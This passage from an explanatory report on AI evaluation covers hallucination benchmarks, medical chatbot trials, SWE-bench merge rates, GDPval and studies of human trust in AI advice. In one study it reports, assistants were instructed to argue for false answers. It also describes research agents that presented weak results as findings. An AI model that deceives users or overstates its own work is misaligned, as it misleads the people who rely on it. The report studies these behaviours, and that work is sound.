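*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), run by the company Artificial Analysis, is one of the main benchmarks of this kind. It contains 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and software. Models must answer from memory and are told to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises the expected score even when a model is only slightly more than 50% likely to be right.

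When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Since then, the most accurate model has often not had the highest net score. The table covers the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and two earlier states of the leaderboard.

| Leaderboard | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
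|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 |
| When GPT-5.5 was new | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| When GPT-6 Astra was new | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Current version | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

The first two differences are substantial. GPT-5 got more questions right than Claude 4.1 Opus, but it also gave wrong answers to about 49% of all the questions, compared with about 31% for Claude. GPT-5.5 had a net score of 20, well behind Gemini's 33. In the third row, Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra by one point, which could easily be chance. The scores in the last row aren't directly comparable with the others, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

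Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both measures mainly because of its greater knowledge. Its accuracy is 79% and its net score is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It therefore gave a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, to more than half of the 21% of questions that it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

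With a penalty of 9 points per mistake, the same answers from Fable 5.2 would score about −29, which is worse than if it had answered no questions. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, so it would almost certainly rank higher. Fable 5.2 might well answer fewer questions if its instructions stated such a penalty. But a clinic that would accept at most a one in ten risk of error can't assume that the model with the highest net score is the best choice.

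The mild penalty for wrong answers also hides trade-offs between models from the same company. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. The newer model got roughly two more questions in every hundred right and two more wrong. Their net scores were therefore level, although few doctors would accept an extra wrong answer in exchange for an extra right one.

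A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing nearly every question, so a low rate doesn't prove that it can recognise its own mistakes. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. *Know2Guess* (2026) measured excessive refusal in small open models. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have tried. Qwen3.5-9B did much better, declining 92% of the first kind and under 6% of the second, although it got only 48% of the answerable questions right.

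A clinic could run a similar check with invented drugs and diseases, for which any confident description is wrong. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models behaved very similarly on concepts that don't exist and on rare real ones. The clinic would also need to include ordinary questions to find out how often the model refuses when it could have helped.

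## Do high scores predict good results in professional work?

A model can score well, answer consistently and indicate when its answers may be wrong, yet still be of little help to the people who consult it. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast results outside the test. The best evidence would compare the benchmark scores of many models with the results of people who used them at work, but nobody seems to have compiled it. Most studies follow between one and five models, which is enough to check whether a high score comes with good results, but not whether higher-scoring models are more useful.

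### A trial of chatbots with 1,298 people

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomized trial of whether language models that pass medical licensing exams help ordinary people decide what to do about their symptoms (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case.

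The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups could chat for as long as they liked, each with one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each person did at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. Each response gave a course of action and the conditions the person had considered. The conditions counted as right if they included at least one from the doctors' list.

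The researchers also gave each scenario directly to each model 60 times. The table's last column shows how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the participants' conversations with the models.

| Model | Alone: relevant condition | Alone: right course of action | With people: relevant condition mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
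| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

These models almost always named a relevant condition when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which didn't use the chatbots, chose the right course of action about as often and was better at naming conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if the chatbot users were right about 33% of the time, the control group was right about 46% of the time.

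Exam scores gave too favourable a picture even before any participants were involved. On average, the models alone chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. Knowing what can cause a sudden headache is evidently different from knowing whether to call an ambulance. (Some of these errors may come from the way the question is put. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes this point about tests of consumer health chatbots.)

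### Where the information got lost

The models mentioned a relevant condition less often in conversation than they did alone, mainly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two answered correctly at first and then added wrong suggestions when the person supplied more detail. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

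Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to split the fall in accuracy from 95% to 34% into three parts. Accuracy dropped to 83% when the model got a single message written by a participant instead of the doctors' full description, and to 64% in back-and-forth conversation. The remaining 30 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Raman and colleagues argue that better benchmarks could detect the first 31 points of the loss,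 because testers can collect realistic messages and conversations, but only experiments with people can measure the other 30.

They warn that the size of each step depends on the order of the changes. It would also be unfair to attribute the last 30 points to people ignoring good advice, because a conversation counted as a success if a relevant condition came up at all, even among several wrong ones. The participant then had to guess which suggestion to believe.

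Bean and colleagues checked whether two tests without human participants would have predicted these results. First, they picked 236 questions from MedQA, the licensing-style benchmark, that matched the conditions in the scenarios. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. Second, they replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. Across scenarios, their scores were unrelated to people's scores for identifying conditions and only weakly related for choosing a course of action.

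The models' ranking when tested alone also showed no sign of carrying over to conversation. Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions when tested alone and Command R+ was the worst, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The differences in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to establish much about rankings.

The trial has two important limitations. First, the participants were paid £2.25 to pretend to be ill. People who are really ill know their own symptoms without reading them off a page and have more reason to take care, though they may also be frightened. Second, the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that are now several generations old. A newer model might ask better questions and so get some of the information that people leave out. Bean and colleagues expect newer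 models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do any better.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2026. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports on the use of one such system in a working primary care clinic. But a feasibility study tests whether a system is workable, and finding out whether patients are better off requires a comparison group.

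### Models against doctors

Models often outperform doctors when both work from the same written information. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The cases included randomly chosen patients from a Boston emergency department, and the model's diagnoses were better than the doctors'. Bean and colleagues cite the same study as finding that doctors who used a model did only slightly better than doctors who didn't, and that both groups did worse than the model alone. They cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI system.

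This is evidence that models with high scores on medical exams can also do well on real cases. But the comparison leaves out part of the doctor's job, because somebody had already questioned and examined the patients and written down what mattered. In the Oxford trial, much of the loss in performance happened at that stage.

Other work with hospital records is less favourable to the models. Raman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, in which models that did well on licensing exams did up to 15% worse when diagnosing patients from a hospital database. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built the benchmark MR-Bench from hospital data and report a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on clinical decisions. These results don't contradict Brodeur's, because a model can do worse on real cases than on exams and still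 do better than doctors, who probably find real cases harder too.

### Clinicians with a model in Nairobi

The most encouraging results from daily practice come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records, which uses GPT-4o to check each record in the background as the clinician fills it in. The tool returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to open and acknowledge a red one before they continue.

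*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of the visits without the tool had a diagnostic error. A clinic of experienced specialists might have fewer errors to prevent and so gain much less. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

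*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the control group. Patients were spread unevenly over the 16 clinics, and one clinic accounted for 23% of the AI group but 9% of the controls. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the data were consistent with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more.

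The trial found no significant benefit to patients, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Treatment rarely failed in either group, which makes small improvements hard to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events as rare as hospital admissions and deaths.

The quality of the records did improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects better care, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make the same care look better to reviewers. There was no clear difference in how clinicians handled high blood pressure, malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever. Raman and colleagues describe a similar pattern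 in a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues. Reviewers rated health workers' notes more favourably when a model had helped, but the workers were no better at deciding which patients to test.

Clinicians often disregarded good advice, and a more accurate model would do little to change that. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal and considered 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%.

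The Oxford trial and the Nairobi studies both used GPT-4o, with much the same exam scores. It gave members of the public no benefit in the Oxford trial but helped clinical officers in Nairobi produce better-rated records. In Nairobi, a trained person decided what to write down, the software requested advice automatically, and the advice went to someone equipped to judge it. These differences would help a clinic predict its own results more than a slightly higher MedQA score would.

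### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Software allows a more direct comparison, because a program can be tested automatically and then reviewed by the people who would have to maintain it. METR made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified counts a repair as correct if it passes hidden tests, some of which are faulty. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the code and decides whether to merge it into the program.

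METR hired four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 repairs by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who or what had written the code. METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

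Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

The 68% baseline comes from a small sample and has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's published intervals leave out. A lower baseline would make the models look better, but a gap would remain. Going by METR's reported averages, the gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and about 30 at the high end.

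METR does not call this a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and got no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a repair after the first review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the models' repairs easier to accept. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

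Test scores were also a poor guide to the differences between models. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the reviewed tasks, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Claude models. METR had also found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. The slowdown is a little less surprising if many of those solutions needed rewriting.

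### GDPval and other tests of office work

OpenAI introduced GDPval in 2025 to cover a wider range of jobs. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals then compared each model's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI reported that same year that the best models were approaching the experts' quality.

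GDPval is much closer to professional work than a multiple-choice exam. But if graders prefer the model's version half the time, the model is about as good as the expert on the typical task, and its failures may still be worse than the expert's. The model also gets the whole assignment at once, with the files it needs, while people at work often have to find out what the client wants. METR suspects that what it learned from software also applies to a version of GDPval, but hasn't tested this.

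Results for the newest models are incomplete. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's two ARC-AGI-3 scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, nevertheless advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards".

Models have scored lower on newer tests. Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) presents 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. The best model scored 12% when the benchmark came out in early November. In Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra takes first place later that month, despite doing badly at software engineering. *GDPx* argues that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy, as GDPval does, because AI will matter most in a few valuable ones. That may be right for an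 investor, but GDPval's approach would be more useful to an accountant or an estate agent who wants to know about their own job.

The GDPx and GDPval results are compatible because a benchmark's designers choose how difficult its tasks are. The GDPx tasks were chosen to challenge the best models, so a score of 12% doesn't mean that models can do 12% of a banker's work. Nor does a high GDPval score mean that they can do nearly all of it. Neither benchmark measures whether the work was useful to a client.

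### Proofs that nobody could have leaked

Mathematics has produced the clearest evidence of ability in 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d,

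determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For an n × n table, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of n! products, and they differ only in that the permanent has no minus signs. With 20 rows, there are more than two quintillion products. A shortcut computes the determinant in about n³ steps, or several thousand for 20 rows. The new theorem proves that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n.

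Leaked answers can't explain this result, because no proof existed to leak. The models had surely read decades of partial results and may have used ideas from them, as any mathematician would. They also couldn't have succeeded through a lucky guess or hints in a list of options. Easy grading is also an unlikely explanation, because both proofs come in a version for Lean, a program that checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

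Lean can't check that the theorem means what people think it means. If someone had defined the permanent wrongly in the formal version, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement. So mathematicians still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but that is far less work than checking a long proof line by line.

With such a checker, the reliability of whoever wrote the proof hardly matters. Suppose a source is right with probability p, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

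p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

A less reliable model can produce more trustworthy results if its answers are checked more strictly. If mathematicians use a model whose proofs are right only 1% of the time, and a checker that accepts every correct proof and one in 10,000 wrong ones, about 99% of the accepted proofs will be right. If a clinic uses a model that is right 90% of the time, and a nurse accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, only 94.7% of the accepted answers will be right. The mathematicians can also run their model as many times as their budget allows. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof.

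Automatic software tests fall somewhere in between. METR's adjusted averages imply that the tests passed more than a third of the repairs that maintainers would have rejected.

The proofs are therefore strong evidence of what models can do but weak evidence of how often they do it. A single success on a famous problem is a pass@k result (at least one success in k attempts) with an unknown k, because the public doesn't know how many other problems the same models failed to solve. This is a minor concern in mathematics, since earlier failures don't make a correct proof any less correct. But in medicine, a patient gets one diagnosis, and a proof checker such as Lean can't verify it.

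### Is the gap with open-ended work growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). A task is verifiable if a person or program can check success quickly and objectively, as Lean does with a mathematical proof. Open-ended work, such as choosing a research question or recognising that an approach has failed, has no such check. They were writing about measuring AI's progress in AI research, but the idea would also explain why models with high benchmark scores disappoint in other fields, since benchmarks consist largely of verifiable tasks and professional work is often open-ended.

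Their evidence comes from a project all three worked on. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but were not yet public. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write its own paper. The original researchers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

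The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial data sets and presented the weak results as findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers that the agents consulted had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A repeat of one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

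The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to the same questions, so they may have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues published their materials for one of the papers so that others can judge. AI-written papers have also passed blind review, including one accepted by the main ACL conference in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues reply that developers can submit many papers and report only the accepted ones. They also say that reviewing at these conferences is close to random, and that about half of the papers accepted at one of them would have been rejected if reviewed again. These objections weaken the blind acceptances as evidence, but they also show how hard it is to evaluate open-ended research.

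Two rejected papers can show that a gap exists, but showing that it is growing takes results from at least two points in time. METR's study is one of the few with such data. The share of repairs that maintainers would accept rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share passing the tests, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference could be chance. When METR kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence for a slower rise weak.

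Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly, and that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He cites a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB, on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November, though the two figures appear to come from different versions of the leaderboard. He also cites a benchmark in which models rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and AI safety and are scored on how closely they match experts. If the trend continues, he expects models to equal the experts in the first half of 2028.

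Todd's examples are good evidence against the view that progress is confined to mathematics and code. But most of them are benchmarks, so they have the same problem as MedQA. A model could agree with experts about finished arguments but be unable to come up with a good one. His figures for spending and book sales measure demand, which can rise for cheap, mediocre work. Also, his claim doesn't quite contradict the one about a growing gap. If one score rises from 20% to 80% while another rises from 0% to 16%, both have improved quickly, but the gap has grown. The gap will shrink once the first score nears 100%, whatever happens to the models' abilities.

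The cases from medicine and mathematics fit the distinction less neatly than the one from software. In the Oxford trial, doctors had agreed on the right answers in advance, so the task was easy to check, and the models did well on much of it when working alone. The results were poor because people had to describe the symptoms and choose among the suggestions, not because the task was open-ended. Anyone with Lean can check the proof of VP ≠ VNP, but finding it must have involved choosing a strategy and abandoning dead ends, which the research agents did badly. The models used for the proof were different and newer, which may be the whole explanation. Another possibility is that constant feedback from a checker makes up for poor judgement by showing at every step whether the model has gone wrong.

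These explanations lead to different predictions. If the models were simply too weak, newer ones should write acceptable papers under the same conditions. If they depended on the checker, newer models should improve much less on research questions than on proofs. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, which would provide some of the data needed to test these predictions.

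## Can people tell when to trust a fluent answer?

Mathematicians who have a proof checker don't need to trust the model that wrote the proof. A nurse at the clinic usually has only the answer to judge by, and models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. She might follow a wrong answer, which is called overreliance, or reject a right one, which is called underreliance. An experiment has to measure both, because someone who rejects every answer would show no overreliance.

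Calibration and discrimination apply to a model's readers as well as to the model. User calibration is how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches how often those answers are right. Readers with good discrimination are more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

### What readers can't see in an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions. Each of the 301 participants read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible responses.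 Participants never saw these probabilities.

In the table, calibration error is better when it is lower and discrimination (AUROC) when it is higher, with 0.5 for guessing.

| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | People, usual explanations | People, wording matched to model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
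| GPT-4o mini, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

Given a right answer and a wrong one, each with the usual explanation, people would have been more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time. The models' own probabilities would have been higher for the right one at least 74% of the time. So the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations didn't convey.

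The evidence that people trust models too much is less consistent. People's calibration error exceeded the model's by 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, but by only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so participants saw far more low-confidence answers than an ordinary user would. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. Participants had no way of knowing about this difference, and the same level of trust might have been about right for the larger sample. The low AUROCs are more worrying, because how well people tell right answers from wrong ones depends much less on the share that are right.

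Participants had little knowledge of their own. They also answered the MMLU questions themselves, and kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers.

### Longer explanations and honest wording

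Steyvers and colleagues then varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. The briefest versions only named the answer and stated a level of confidence, as in "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest. Both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from chance, partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence. People also trusted "sure" more than "somewhat sure" and "somewhat sure" more than "not sure", so expressions of uncertainty could help readers if they reflected the model's actual confidence.

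To estimate how much, the researchers kept only the ratings where the answer's wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when confidence was 65% or less, and "sure" when it was above 75%. In these ratings, shown in the table's last column, people's discrimination improved for all three models, by between 0.05 and 0.11, and their calibration error fell.

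This was a simulation, since no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which exaggerates the benefit. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.65 and their calibration error 0.20, still better than with the usual explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and differently worded instructions to the models gave similar results.

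Matched wording did not make participants' own answers more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. It would help more when someone can check a doubtful answer, as a nurse can by asking a doctor. Simply telling a model to sound unsure can also change its answer. Asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When told to briefly explain why it was unsure, it ended by naming a different option as correct.

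### Assistants with orders to be wrong

The participants in that study never found out whether the answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their trust as they gain experience with an assistant. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. The researchers chose hard questions, and 90 students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

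Participants then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it argued against every participant's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

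The first two experiments, with 251 students in total, used GPT-4.5. For the fifth conversation, the researchers picked a question that the participant felt very unsure about, and the assistant was right about half the time. In the third experiment, with 420 students, they picked the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. Anyone who followed the assistant in that experiment gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The table shows how many people did so in the fifth conversation.

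| Assistant's record | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Confident and right, with feedback | Confident and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | – | – |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how often people followed it, and even the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, people followed the assistant that had always been right much more often than the one that had always been wrong.

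Feedback also made participants more likely to give up a right answer when the assistant had always been right. With feedback, 67% did so, compared with 38% without it. Their mistake was reasonable, because feedback had shown them that the assistant was right on all four earlier questions, while they had been confidently wrong on two of them. They had learned how good the assistant was in general, but not whether its fifth answer was right. A run of good answers could similarly make the clinic's staff less likely to question a bad one.

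Feedback about an assistant's bad record didn't help people recognise its good answers. In the first experiment, participants whose assistant had always been wrong were, if anything, moved less by its true claims than by its false ones. So feedback reduced overreliance on a poor assistant by lowering trust in all its answers, which can also increase underreliance.

How the assistant made its case mattered too. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer, instead of having a conversation with the assistant. In the final round, hints changed 17% of answers and conversations changed 42%.

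### Noticing a mistake without acting on it

Participants without feedback did notice some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But this resistance didn't make them more sceptical of the assistant in the fifth conversation.

Pooling conversations from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident in their first answer. When people were 50% confident, true and false claims were about equally persuasive. When they were 90% confident, true claims succeeded about 17 percentage points more often. People are therefore best at spotting a model's mistakes on subjects they know well, where they have the least reason to consult it.

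People's stated trust can also differ from their behavior. In the first experiment, participants with feedback rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% followed it in the last conversation. This is a reason for caution with surveys of trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 187 mostly German and Swiss users about ChatGPT's false statements. About half reported that their trust hadn't changed, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Those answers don't show how many users now check what they read.

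One participant in that survey would trust an answer completely if a mistake didn't matter, but only 70% to 80% if it had to be correct. People should require a higher chance that an answer is right before acting on it without checking when a mistake matters more, but the stakes don't change that chance.

The percentages from Jones and colleagues' experiments don't measure how often ordinary users are misled, because most chatbots aren't instructed to defend false answers and the participants earned nothing for being right. Mistakes in ordinary use might be easier to spot because the model hasn't been told to defend them, or harder because they are rarer. The comparison between people with and without feedback is more reliable, because the third experiment assigned participants to those groups at random.

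### Models against human advisers

In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone who received advice also got feedback. People's final answers agreed with the model 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time, but those figures include conversations in which the adviser supported what the person already believed. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the rates were about 71% for GPT-5 and 48% for human advisers, calculated from the published results.

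The human advisers were members of the public with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer, so the result doesn't show that patients would trust a chatbot over a doctor. GPT-5 also wrote messages about four times as long and used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people. Even when arguing for a true answer, the human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations, and GPT-5 did so in about 5%.

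Thinking that GPT-5 was an AI probably wasn't the only reason people followed its advice. About half of the people with a human adviser thought the adviser was an AI, and they followed the advice about as often as those who thought it came from a person. A good record helped only the model. In the last conversation, people followed GPT-5 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. They followed human advisers 51% and 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a computer's past performance to continue, or that human advisers may have explained their answers too poorly to get credit for being right.

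### What one answer suggests about the next

Feedback on past answers is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the way people draw these conclusions the "human generalization function". It maps a question, and whether the model got it right, to a person's belief about whether the model would get another question right. Someone who sees a model solve a hard calculus problem will probably expect it to be able to do long division.

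The researchers collected about 19,000 examples of these inferences across 79 tasks from MMLU and BIG-Bench, another collection of benchmarks. The inferences were regular enough for a program to predict them. They work well when made about people but less well when made about models, because models' abilities are uneven. When mistakes had serious consequences, stronger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

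Suppose, for example, that the clinic has ten kinds of task, with 100 questions of each. The weak model gets 98% right on three kinds and 50% on the other seven. The strong model gets 98% right on nine kinds but only 60% on the tenth, reading handwritten charts. After trying the weak model, the staff see its failures and use it only for the three kinds it does well. After trying the strong model on difficult diagnoses, they assume it can also read handwriting, so they use it for everything.

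| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 questions | Questions staff give it | Mistakes in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 64.4% | 300 | 6 |
| Strong | 94.2% | 1,000 | 58 |

The strong model gives 942 right answers in use and the weak one 294. If each right answer is worth 1 point and each mistake costs c points, the weak model is more useful when

294 − 6c > 942 − 58c

which happens when c is more than about 12.5. A missed appointment would cost less than that, but a wrong drug dose could easily cost more.

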